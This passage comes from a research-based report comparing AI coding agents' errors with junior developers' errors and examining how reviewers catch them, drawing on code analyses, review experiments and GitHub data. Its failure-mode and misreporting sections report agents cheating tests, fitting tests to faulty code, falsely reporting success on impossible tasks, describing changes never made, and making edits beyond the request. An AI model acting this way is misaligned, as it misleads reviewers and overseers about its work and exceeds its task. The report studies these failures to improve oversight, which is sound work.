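Cotroneo and colleagues analysed this code without running it. They used static analysis tools, which read code and flag patterns likely to cause trouble, and sorted the flags with two classification schemes. Orthogonal Defect Classification groups defects by what is wrong. An assignment defect is a variable that is set wrongly or never used, an algorithm defect is faulty or convoluted logic, an interface defect is a bad connection between parts of a program, and a checking defect is missing validation or error handling. Two more categories cover timing and the structure of functions and classes. The Common Weakness Enumeration is a public catalogue of security weaknesses, such as command injection, in which an attacker inserts their own commands into a program.

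| Share of functions with at least one flag | People | ChatGPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, Python | 55.5% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Defect, Java | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
| Security weakness, Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Security weakness, Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |

People do better than some models on defects and worse than others. They have the smallest share of functions with security warnings in both languages, and this share understates the gap because people's functions are about twice as long. Per thousand lines of Python, it works out to about 7 security warnings in people's code and 20 to 27 in the models'.

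The kinds of defect differ too. Almost half of the defects in people's Python are uses of parts of a program that another programmer has marked as internal, which people often do deliberately. The models' most common defect is an argument (a piece of input) that a function accepts but never uses. In Java, people wrote tangled logic, while the models left in debugging printouts. The tools flagged command injection 13,419 times in ChatGPT's Python and 2,243 times in people's, but flagged poor handling of unusual conditions 1,539 times in ChatGPT's and 13,157 times in people's.

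These figures are weak evidence of the error rates of today's agents. The ChatGPT versions come from GPT-3.5 in April 2023, and the other two models are also of an older generation. Each model wrote a first draft without seeing the project or running anything, whereas the human code was finished and published. This probably explains some of the unused arguments, because DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder had to keep the original list of arguments without seeing what the project needed them for. Static analysis would also have missed both mistakes in the shop's discount rule, because code that computes the wrong price can still be tidy.

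### Errors that disappear before review

An agent that runs its own tests fixes some of its mistakes before a reviewer sees the work. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examines such mistakes in the development of a 21,000-line program that recovers data formats from Apple's compiled software. Claude models wrote the entire program, including its tests, over several weeks. Leith searched the transcripts for places where a test failed, the agent edited something and the test then passed. An AI model sorted these candidates, setting aside cases where the agent had broken the code on purpose to see whether a test would fail, and a person checked the cases the model labelled as defects.

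The agent wrote code on 105 occasions, and on 15 of them it made a real error that it fixed before saving the change to the project's history. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be from about 9 to 22 percent. Eight errors were in the tests, four were in the program, and three came from the agent making a correct change without updating the tests or scripts that depended on it.

Someone who read only the finished code would have seen none of the 15 errors. People also fix mistakes before submitting work, and those fixes leave no trace, so Leith had no human rate to compare with. Any comparison of finished code therefore covers only the errors that remain after agents and people have corrected an unknown number of their own. Leith's count also leaves out the errors that matter most to a reviewer, the ones the agent's tests didn't detect.

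He also checked what the agent told its user. Two models from competing companies compared statements from the agent's replies with the code and the transcripts, and a person rechecked 400 of their verdicts and mostly agreed. By Claude's scoring, which closely matched the other model's, 94 percent of simple factual statements were accurate, as were 91 percent of explanations of how existing code worked and 89 percent of diagnoses of a problem. Because a reply contains several statements, between a fifth and a quarter of replies had at least one inaccuracy. Proposed fixes were accurate 79 percent of the time, or 93 percent excluding those the user simply declined.

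Some of the agent's errors are odd. It wrote that certain functions ran "millions of times" half a minute after it had counted fewer than 300,000 calls to each. Another time, when the user couldn't find a file, the agent said the file was in its own separate workspace. It then ran the same command there and got the same error, because the file had never existed. A colleague who got that error would probably have noticed the mistake. But nobody has fact-checked a junior's remarks over several weeks in this way, and the evidence comes from one unusual project.

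### Work that passes its tests

An agent's code can pass tests and still not be ready to merge, though reviewers often relax once tests pass. *Research Update* (2025) describes an early study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Its staff gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests from the original human solution 38 percent of the time. The staff then read 15 of its results and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. By a rough estimate, a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a result that had passed, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a whole task.

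One task was to cut a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's solution is about twice as long as the human one. It also tests whether a count is zero just after adding one to it, which can never be true. These flaws don't make the answer wrong, but they give the next programmer more code to read.

In the later and larger study, METR (2026), four maintainers (the people in charge of a project) from three projects reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, by agents without being told who had written them. The patches addressed problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade solutions to 500 real software problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divided agents' acceptance rates by 68 percent, so an agent with a 34 percent acceptance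 rate would score 50 percent. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

Maintainers refused some patches that worked. They gave one of three main reasons for a refusal: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke something else, or its code was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The share of accepted patches hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but the reason for failure often changed from failing the tests to poor code alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

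The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, while the people had usually revised their work after feedback, so METR doesn't claim to have compared the two on equal terms. In the agents' favour, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model in the study is about a year old. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a more recent benchmark, for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and defined what they would merge. Cognition, which itself sells a coding agent, reports that the most capable models still struggle with the benchmark. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) adds that such a procedure makes judgements of quality more consistent but not objective.

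The benchmark's tests also accept some incorrect patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS project wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, and about 20 percent of 11,041 patches that had passed the old tests failed the new ones. Some of the rejected patches may be correct. When the project inspected its new tests, it found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of one particular solution, and it revised or removed them before the count.

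A merge does not prove that a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. On the main workload, nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. For most of the fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they were no evidence of improvement. Nearly half of the fixes also changed how the software handled inputs that their tests didn't cover.

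Agents' tests can also keep unnecessary code in place. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found 2,717 edits that weren't needed for the solution in 6,724 agent patches that solved their benchmark task. A simulated clean-up undid every edit that the agent's own tests could pass without, but 617 of the unneeded edits remained because those tests depended on them. The clean-up also removed code that the solution needed but the tests didn't check. Only 57.5 percent of what it removed was unneeded.

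### Descriptions that don't match the change

A reviewer usually reads a pull request's description before its code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored how well the two matched in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. The score used simple clues, such as whether a request that mentioned tests had changed any test files, and marked 1.7 percent of the requests as badly mismatched. The real share is probably higher, because the score missed 45 percent of the mismatches in 600 requests that two of the researchers read.

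People then classified 432 requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong. In 45 percent the description mentioned changes that the agent hadn't made, in 22 percent it left out significant changes, and in 19 percent it was little more than placeholder text. Many of these descriptions would not mislead a reviewer. Gong and colleagues warn reviewers about requests with no code and descriptions such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some agents opened a request and never finished. GitHub Copilot had the highest rate of bad mismatches, 8.7 percent, and maintainers accepted only 3.4 percent of those requests. But across all five agents, maintainers merged 115 of the 406 badly mismatched requests.

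People write misleading descriptions too. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged requests from agents with 5,081 from people, and found that the agents' descriptions resembled the code at least as closely. On one measure of similarity, where 1 is the maximum, agents averaged 0.83 and people 0.78. But a description can resemble the code and still be wrong. "Gift cards count towards the threshold" and "gift cards do not count towards the threshold" use nearly the same words, so a measure of this kind would give them nearly the same score. The comparison also covers only merged requests, so it leaves out most of the abandoned ones that Gong and colleagues found.

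Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' documents with much higher rates of misreporting, such as 29 percent for GPT-5.5, but those rates come from impossible coding tasks. Few tasks at work are impossible. If one in fifty were, and an agent misreported 29 percent of those, its user would get a false report on about one task in 170. That fits reasonably well with Leith's finding that routine statements of fact were usually right. The risk of a false report is greatest on the hardest tasks, where a reviewer most needs an honest one.

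### Seven failure modes

A failure mode is a kind of error that a particular agent or person tends to repeat. Evidence supports seven failure modes for agents, though it is stronger for some than for others.

- Invented facts or sources. The agent states something that doesn't exist or that its own evidence contradicts, as with the "millions" of calls. Leith documents this in 2026 models, and lawyers have filed briefs citing court cases that a language model made up. Invented software libraries are more a fault of older models, since an agent that runs its code soon finds that the library is missing.
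- Claims of checks not run. The agent writes that all eleven tests pass when it hasn't run them. The closest evidence from 2026 models is the false reports of success on impossible tasks. The descriptions of changes that agents never made are a related fault, documented in agents of 2025.
- Tests fitted to the code. The expected answer comes from the code under test, like the €99 in the shop's test, or the test would pass whether or not the code worked. *Merged, Not Measured* documents useless tests in agents' merged work, and Claude Opus 4.7's attempts to cheat the tests on impossible tasks show that the wider problem persists in 2026 models.
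- Needless duplication. The agent writes a new routine for rounding prices although the shop already has one. The evidence is mainly from older models, whose code Cotroneo and colleagues describe as repetitive. They base this partly on a smaller vocabulary, which is a weak measure because the models also wrote much less code. METR's maintainers complained of verbose patches from newer agents, but nobody there counted duplicates.
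- Changes beyond the request. The shop asks for a discount rule, and the agent also rewrites the page that prints invoices. The 2,717 unneeded edits are recent evidence of this in agents' work. Ogenrwot and Businge found, however, that agents' merged requests usually touch fewer files than people's, so sprawling changes are not a general habit.
- Silent omissions. The agent adds the discount to the website, leaves it out of the phone app and doesn't mention the app. Fourteen of the 15 results that METR's staff read in 2025 lacked adequate tests, though METR did not record whether the agent had admitted it. The dependent tests that Leith's agent forgot to update are a small example from 2026.
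- A sound solution to the wrong problem. Leith's agent proposed raising a limit in order to recover some missing values. When the user asked for a trial, the agent tried higher limits on 752 lists and recovered nothing, because the fault was in an unrelated part of the program. The gift-card mistake is of the same kind, since the code does competently what nobody at the shop wanted. This failure mode occurs in current agents, but it is the hardest to count, because the counter has to know what the user needed.

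### Where agents and juniors overlap

None of the human comparison groups above consists of juniors. Cotroneo and colleagues used functions written by anyone who had contributed to public projects, and METR's human patches had already passed a real review. So the overlap between agents' errors and juniors' errors is an inference from what people generally expect of beginners.

Agents' work and junior colleagues' work are probably untidy in many of the same ordinary ways. METR found missing tests, thin documentation and disregard for a project's conventions in agents' work, and Glyph expects gaps in the tests from a beginner too. A junior who doesn't yet know the system will also forget to update something that depends on her change, or fix something that wasn't the cause of the problem. A reviewer's existing habits should help him catch these errors.

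Agents may differ from juniors most clearly in making statements that contradict evidence they have just produced, and in writing tests that confirm whatever the code happens to do. Juniors do these things too, and no one has measured how often. Agents may also differ in which strengths and errors occur together. METR's agent could solve the central problem of a task and still leave out the tests, so a reviewer who judges the whole change by its most difficult part will trust it too much.

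Researchers would have to give juniors and agents the same tasks in the same project, let both respond to comments, and record errors before and after each had corrected their own work to settle the matter. Figures from ordinary projects can't replace such an experiment, because somebody decides which tasks go to an agent. Suppose that agents and juniors are equally reliable, making an error in 5 percent of small changes and 20 percent of large ones. If 90 percent of the agents' changes are small but only 50 percent of the juniors' are, the agents will have an error rate of 6.5 percent and the juniors 12.5 percent.

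## Experiments on people checking machine-made or machine-labelled work

Experimenters have studied in two ways whether reviewers find errors, which counting the errors in agents' and juniors' work would not show. Some show people the same work under different labels to learn whether believing that a machine made it changes how they check it. Others give people machine output with known errors and count how many they catch.

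A label saying who wrote the work can change how a reviewer checks it without changing what he finds. The shop's reviewer may read the discount rule more suspiciously because an agent wrote it, and still miss the problem with gift cards. He may also read it exactly as he would read a junior's code and catch fewer mistakes.

### Human code under a false label

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations while they reviewed code. The participants had seven years' experience on average. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. All of the code came from two popular open-source projects, and people had written it before ChatGPT existed.

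In two of the four files, one or two passages carried a label attributing them to CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool. The label included a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers rotated the labels, so some participants saw a passage with its label and others saw it without. They also told everyone to imagine a company that allows AI-generated code only if it is labelled, so an unlabelled passage presumably looked like a colleague's work.

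The eye tracker recorded fixations, which are pauses of more than 200 milliseconds at one point, and saccades, which are the jumps between them. The total length of the fixations shows how long someone spent taking in a passage. Short saccades suggest reading line by line, and long ones suggest skimming.

Participants looked longer at code with the AI label. They spent about five seconds more on a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds without the label, and about 15 seconds more (60 percent) on a more complex 25-line passage. The label made little difference on short, simple passages. The estimates for single passages are rough because people read at very different speeds, but the overall effect is clearly above zero.

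The jumps were about the same length with and without the label. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people reviewed the labelled code for longer but no more thoroughly. That conclusion depends on a narrow meaning of "thoroughly". Someone who reads a passage line by line twice makes jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, but most people would say the person who read it twice was more thorough.

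The extra time may have come partly from using the prompt in the label, as well as from suspicion. Comparing code with a prompt takes time even for someone who trusts the tool. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven treated it as documentation, and two did both. A third condition, with a label that named the tool but gave no prompt, would have separated the two explanations.

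In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 had changed what they looked for, depending on their opinion of AI. Those who trusted it expected sound logic and looked for untidy or inconsistent code, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. One test manager expected more logical errors from people than from AI, and reported paying little attention to labelled code unless there was time to spare. The eye tracker nevertheless recorded more time on the labelled passages.

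A game developer explained why complex code in particular might get a longer look. To the developer, a person who wrote something strangely complex had put effort into it and probably had a reason, but the same complexity in a function from an AI tool just looked strange. Judging the two differently is reasonable if complex code takes a person more effort to write than it takes an AI tool.

The researchers had inserted faults into all four files, such as wrong variables and missing checks. But they didn't score whether anyone found them, and they told participants that they wouldn't assess performance. The design was otherwise enough to measure the label's effect on catching errors, but without those scores the experiment can't show whether the extra 15 seconds helped participants find faults.

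### Whether the label changes the decision

Rahman and colleagues summarise three other experiments, which recorded what people decided. In the largest, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed revision to some code. They varied the code's complexity and whether the label credited a person or an AI. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

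This kind of result doesn't rule out an effect of the label. If each developer had made one decision and half had seen each label, the margin of error on the difference in acceptance rates would have been about ten percentage points, so a label that changed one decision in twenty could easily go unnoticed. A very large effect still looks unlikely in that task.

The complexity result may matter more for reviewers of agents' work. METR's maintainers complained of verbose patches, and the agent's discount rule in the invented example was more than four times as long as the junior's. Length and complexity aren't the same, but if agents write more complicated code than juniors do for the same task, reviewers could accept more of the agents' mistakes even if they don't care who wrote the code.

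Huang and colleagues (not the group that modelled delegation) had earlier given 37 students pull requests credited to a man, a woman or a machine, and recorded the students' eye movements and brain activity. The students accepted requests labelled as the machine's less often. Rahman and colleagues note that the difference was small, and that the supposed machine was an automated repair tool that predated language models. The students had little reason to think a machine could program fluently, so their scepticism may not carry over to agents.

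Tang and colleagues asked 28 students to check and repair code that a language model had actually written. Students who knew where the code came from put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures than those who didn't. Khojah and colleagues add that these students also searched more and looked back and forth more often between the code and its comments. This is the most encouraging result for labels, but the students had to repair the code themselves, which gave them an immediate reason to understand it, whereas a reviewer can simply approve it.

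The label may also change where people look. According to Khojah and colleagues, an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a patch was automated. Checking the tests is useful if someone independent wrote them, but if the agent did, a reviewer at the shop would find the test that expects €99 and be reassured.

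*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, credited either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice made their diagnoses less accurate to a similar extent in both cases. At least some of what people call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice when unsure. The experiment didn't include advice credited to a junior colleague, which probably has less influence than an expert's.

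These experiments make it fairly likely that an AI label changes how long people look and what they look at, but the evidence that it changes what they accept is weak. None of the experiments compared an agent with a junior colleague. Some participants in the eye-tracking study said they review known or senior colleagues less thoroughly, so reviews could differ as much between two human authors as between a person and a machine.

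### What people catch in an agent's analysis

The closest test of reviewing an agent's finished work is by Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They recruited 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, software engineering, product management and design. Eight counted as experts in data analysis, based on their ratings of their own skills.

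In one part of the session, participants got a plan for an analysis and then a finished notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary. The instructions presented both as the work of the participant's AI agent. The analysis was supposed to find out which employees used an AI tool and whether using it was related to time spent in meetings or on email. The researchers had planted eight defects, five in both documents and three only in the notebook. Participants had to improve the plan and criticise the notebook without help from AI.

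More than half of the participants raised most of the defects stated in the text. For example, 70 percent objected that the analysis left out everyone who didn't use the tool, although the request was partly about those people. Almost nobody raised the defects that required checking a claim against its evidence. In one case, the notebook reported correlations of about −0.005, which means practically no relationship. The commentary beside them explained what a negative relationship would mean without mentioning that there wasn't one. None of the 20 participants pointed this out.

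The two defects require different checks. A reader has to know what the request was about and notice a sentence that conflicts with it to object to the missing employees. The commentary sounds sensible, so to object to it the reader has to look up the number it refers to and recall what such a number means. The false claim that functions ran "millions of times" was an error of the second kind, and so is a description of changes that an agent never made.

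These catch rates could overstate or understate how often people catch faults in ordinary review. Participants knew they were there to criticise, which most likely made them more alert than someone with a queue of pull requests. But they wrote free-form comments and had 30 minutes for both documents, so a person might have noticed a small fault and left it out to write about a bigger one. One researcher decided which comments counted as a catch. With 20 participants, even a catch rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

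In the main part of the session, before this exercise, participants had spent 30 minutes working with an agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data that doesn't record who left. Without guidance, the agent makes up the missing information in a circular way. It might label people who work late as leavers, then use late working to predict who leaves. The resulting accuracy of 90 percent or more looks excellent but is meaningless, because the model is tested against labels the agent made up.

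Fifteen participants, six of them experts, got as far as a trained model. Four of the six experts and seven of the nine others handed in a model with this flaw without noticing it, so expertise gave little protection. The task description had explicitly stated that the data lacked this information, yet when the researchers asked afterwards whether it was there, three of the eight experts and five of the 12 others couldn't answer correctly.

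The participants who best understood what had been built had stayed most involved in the work, but they finished less of it. Those with a high score for understanding had completed 30 percent of the required notebook on average, compared with 76 percent for the rest. A reviewer who receives an agent's finished work is in the position of the second group, because he had little part in making it. The same is true of a junior's work, but he can usually question her about it.

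Participants who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in the result, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. A manager would therefore learn little about the quality of the work by asking reviewers how sure they are.

### What experts catch in an AI's judgements

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) planted errors in an AI system's scores for teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and explanation for each quality, stated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points and kept 26 of these planted errors for the analysis. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

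Participants caught 44 percent of the wrong scores that had been planted, counting a rating of 1 or 2 on a five-point agreement scale as a catch. They caught 51 percent of the scores that were too generous and 40 percent of those that were too harsh. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29 percent for scores that were off by two points to 41 percent at three points and 55 percent at four. Participants also disagreed with 10 percent of the scores that were about right.

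An objection is less likely to be right when errors are rare. About a quarter of the scores in this analysis were planted errors, so roughly six in ten objections were justified. If only 4 percent of the scores were wrong and people reacted the same way, about one in six objections would be justified. A reviewer whose objections are usually wrong may well stop objecting, and would then catch a smaller share of the errors too.

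Participants revised only 21 percent of their own scores where the AI's score was a planted error, hardly more than the 17 percent where it was right. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that people recognise bad output without acting on it. But the participants had already scored the video themselves, so someone who gave a clear explanation a 4 and then saw the AI give it a 1 should disagree and keep the 4.

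Scoring first probably also helped them, because each person had their own answer to compare with the AI's. Reviewers of an agent's work seldom have one, and without it they can miss errors. The narrator of one video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division, and in the first round all 12 participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One admitted not knowing enough biology to judge. This is a single case, which the researchers picked because the AI system had found the error, but it illustrates that reviewers can't catch a mistake about something they don't know, whether an agent or a colleague made it.

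### What doctors do with wrong suggestions

The figures most often quoted for automation bias come from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Sánchez reports that they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

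| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. This drop doesn't measure how much wrong suggestions hurt compared with working alone, because correct suggestions presumably improve ratings too. The experiment also used no real AI system, the answers had no consequences, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong. Sánchez therefore treats the result as evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, not as an estimate of how often it does so at work.

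A smaller experiment he describes tested the opposite fault, where the machine overlooks something. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. Of the cancers the system missed, the readers caught a median of 71 percent when working alone and 39 percent when using the system, although the images were the same. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was nothing to find, but the size of this effect remains uncertain because the experiment had only ten readers and used deliberately difficult cases.

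An agent's omissions may affect a reviewer in a similar way. When its description lists the website, the tests and the documentation, the reviewer doesn't think of the phone app. A junior's description can have the same effect, but a reviewer who knows the junior has never worked on the app has a reason to ask about it.

Warning people about AI errors may not fully protect them from being misled. Sánchez also describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given AI suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

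### Why looking longer may not catch more

A reviewer who spends 60 percent longer on a passage seems likely to find more of its errors. Khojah and colleagues cite a study by Chandrika and colleagues in which reviewers who looked longer at faulty code also found more of the faults. But those reviewers could have looked longer because they had already noticed something odd.

Catching an error takes several steps. The reviewer has to read the passage with attention, compare it with whatever would reveal the mistake, recognise the conflict, and then report it. Suppose he reads a given passage attentively 80 percent of the time, makes the right comparison in 10 percent of those cases, and recognises and reports the conflict in 90 percent of what remains. His catch rate is

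0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.2 percent.

If an AI label makes him look longer and raises the first figure to 95 percent, the catch rate rises only to about 8.6 percent. If he instead makes the right comparison half the time, the catch rate rises to 36 percent, even though he reads no more attentively. These numbers are invented, but the defects in the notebook that nobody caught suggest that the comparison is often the weak step.

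At the shop, the reviewer could spend an hour on the lines that add up the basket and still miss the gift-card mistake, because the policy isn't in those lines. A longer look might be enough to catch the junior's boundary mistake, since "more than €100" is on the screen and the request is one line long.

One designer in the notebook experiment, who was reading without such a comparison, told Ma and colleagues that she "cannot really pick out issues" but would "keep reading". She and another designer read the agent's output line by line, but their notebooks each scored only 38 percent for validity.

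A longer review gives the reviewer more chances to notice an error and the time needed for any comparison they think to make. But a company that measures minutes per review, or tells its staff to be "extra careful" with AI code, can't infer from longer reviews that reviewers are missing fewer errors.

### Why a suggestion differs from a finished artifact

The radiologists and the teaching experts judged suggestions that each answered one known question, and they had access to the evidence for answering it independently. The reviewer of a code change or a report gets the finished result of many decisions, without knowing how many of them are wrong or even where the decisions are.

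Suppose a tool had asked the shop's staff, "Should gift cards count towards the €100? Suggested answer: yes." Anyone who knew the policy would have answered no at once. In the agent's pull request, the same decision is somewhere in 140 lines of working code, and no one asks the reviewer about it. The catch rate for wrong decisions inside an artifact may therefore be much lower than the 44 percent for wrong suggestions.

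In other respects an artifact is easier to check. A reviewer can run code, try an awkward case, and compare one part with another, whereas a radiologist with an ambiguous image has nothing to run. The radiologists' poor results may partly reflect how hard it is to overrule advice when the evidence is unclear, so the suggestion experiments don't establish an upper limit on how well code reviewers can do.

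Work with several errors also gives the reviewer several chances to find one. If there are three errors and he has an independent 44 percent chance of catching each, he catches at least one 82 percent of the time, but all three only 9 percent of the time. If finding one error makes him reject the work or start again more carefully, the rate for single errors understates how well the review protects the company. If he corrects that error and approves the rest, he usually misses the other two.

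A draft reply to a patient falls in between, because it is complete but short. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies of such drafts. In one of them, Chen and colleagues had oncologists assess GPT-4's replies to 100 made-up messages, and about 7 percent of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. In three trials with real patient messages, clinicians used only 12 to 20 percent of the drafts. A doctor who rejects a draft spends a few minutes writing a reply. Rejecting an agent's pull request can take a day and a half of a programmer's time, which gives the reviewer a stronger motive to find it acceptable. The usage figures don't show how many dangerous drafts the clinicians recognised, since they may have ignored most drafts for being too long or irrelevant.

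### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave the same reviewers both typical agent errors and typical junior errors under both labels. The eye-tracking study varied the label but did not count how many errors reviewers caught. Singh and colleagues varied the label and counted wrong decisions, but they compared simple code with complex code, not the errors of different kinds of authors. The notebook and video experiments compared kinds of error but always used an AI label.

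A combined experiment would start with a set of ordinary code changes. The researchers would prepare two versions of each, one with an error that juniors typically make, such as a wrong boundary, and one with an error that agents typically make, such as a test whose expected answer comes from the faulty code. They would tell some reviewers that a junior colleague wrote a given version and tell others that an agent did. Every reviewer would see all four combinations of error type and stated author, but never the same change twice.

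The combinations matter because a label could help with some errors and hurt with others. These catch rates are invented:

| | Credited to a junior | Credited to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Typical junior error | 70% | 60% |
| Typical agent error | 30% | 45% |
| Average | 50% | 52.5% |

In this invented case, the label makes almost no difference on average, so an experiment that ignored the kind of error would probably report no effect, much as Singh and colleagues did. But the agent label raises the catch rate for agent errors by 15 points and lowers it for junior errors by 10, because it changes what reviewers look for. On these figures, a company should label agents' work honestly and also teach reviewers what to look for, since they miss more than half of the agent errors even with the right label. If real catch rates differed as much between the two kinds of error but didn't change with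 the label, labels would be of little use and companies would have to rely on training or checklists.

The reliability of the results would depend on several details of the design. The two kinds of error would have to be equally harmful, or reviewers might rightly spend more effort on one of them. Reviewers would need descriptions, tests and access to the rest of the project, because many agent errors can't be seen in the changed code alone. The files in the eye-tracking study came without tests. The researchers would also have to keep the polish of the work equal under both labels, or vary it separately, since reviewers may respond more to neat code and a full description than to the author's name. Finally, they would need to include some changes without errors, to count false alarms.

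The hardest requirement is knowing which errors are typical. Until someone directly compares juniors' errors with agents' errors, the researchers would have to rely on the judgement of experienced reviewers. The errors would also become outdated quickly, so a set taken from agents of 2025 might test reviewers on mistakes that current agents rarely make.

The required sample size is manageable. If the reviews are independent, an experiment needs about 160 in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 30 and 45 percent. Testing four combinations would take 640 reviews of faulty changes, or 20 for each of 32 reviewers. If each person also reviewed 20 sound changes, and each review took ten minutes, each person would work for less than seven hours.

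But half of the changes would then be faulty, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If only 4 percent of the changes were faulty, a reviewer would have to read 500 of them to encounter 20 errors, which would take 83 hours. A compromise would be to test most reviewers with many errors and a few with a realistic number, and measure how far the catch rate falls.

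## What software repositories and company records show about review

Researchers can also study review without running an experiment, by reading repositories, which store a project's code and its history, including every pull request, comment and approval. Anyone can read these records for public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, so researchers can compare how thousands of reviewers treated agents' work and people's work. These reviewers' decisions had real consequences, unlike those of most participants in the experiments. But nobody planted errors for them to find, so their catch rates are unknown.

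### Most agents' requests had no review, but people's had slightly less

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. It reports that 61.4 percent had no recorded review, 22.7 percent were reviewed only by other AI agents, and 15.9 percent had at least one human reviewer.

In the repositories where the data included pull requests by both agents and people, 71.1 percent of the agents' 9,616 requests had a recorded review, compared with 65.5 percent of the people's 5,574.

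The two results are consistent because they cover different sets of repositories. Excluding the 9,616 requests from the 33,596 leaves 23,980, of which only 26 percent had a review. Most of the unreviewed work therefore comes from repositories for which the data contain no requests by people. Many of these repositories may each have a single developer who gives an agent a task and merges the result alone, though Duma and colleagues don't establish this. If so, these projects may never have had a review procedure to carry over to agents.

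To find out whether a team treats agents and people differently, it is better to compare them within the same repositories:

| Share of all requests in shared repositories | By agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |

A person took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the agents' requests and 30.8 percent of the people's. The agents' requests got more reviews overall only because AI reviewers commented on more of them. Among requests that had any review, people alone reviewed 8.1 percent of the agents' and 25.2 percent of the people's. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so some of these differences may come from the tasks rather than from who did them.

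### Comments addressed to an agent

Duma and colleagues found that commands to an agent made up 25.9 percent of people's comments on agents' requests and 1.6 percent of those on people's requests. They identified commands using rules that match an agent's name next to a verb such as "fix" or "rebase". Excluding these commands and messages to other automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent requests and 74 per 100 human ones.

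These figures probably exaggerate how much less people review agents' work, because they leave out commands to agents. Someone who writes "@copilot fix the rounding" has read the code and found a fault, and the same words to a junior colleague would count as ordinary review. With commands included, the figures are about 60 and 75 comments per 100 requests. The ordinary comments also include "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so neither pair of figures measures how carefully anyone read the code.

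Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 public projects. When people reviewed agents' code, the conversations had 11.8 percent more rounds than when they reviewed people's code. Conversations about people's code averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is roughly one extra comment in every five conversations. In two thirds of the conversations about agents' code, the agent replied and the exchange continued, so the extra length doesn't all come from the reviewer. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request, and the agent offered to do so but later explained that it could not create pull requests.

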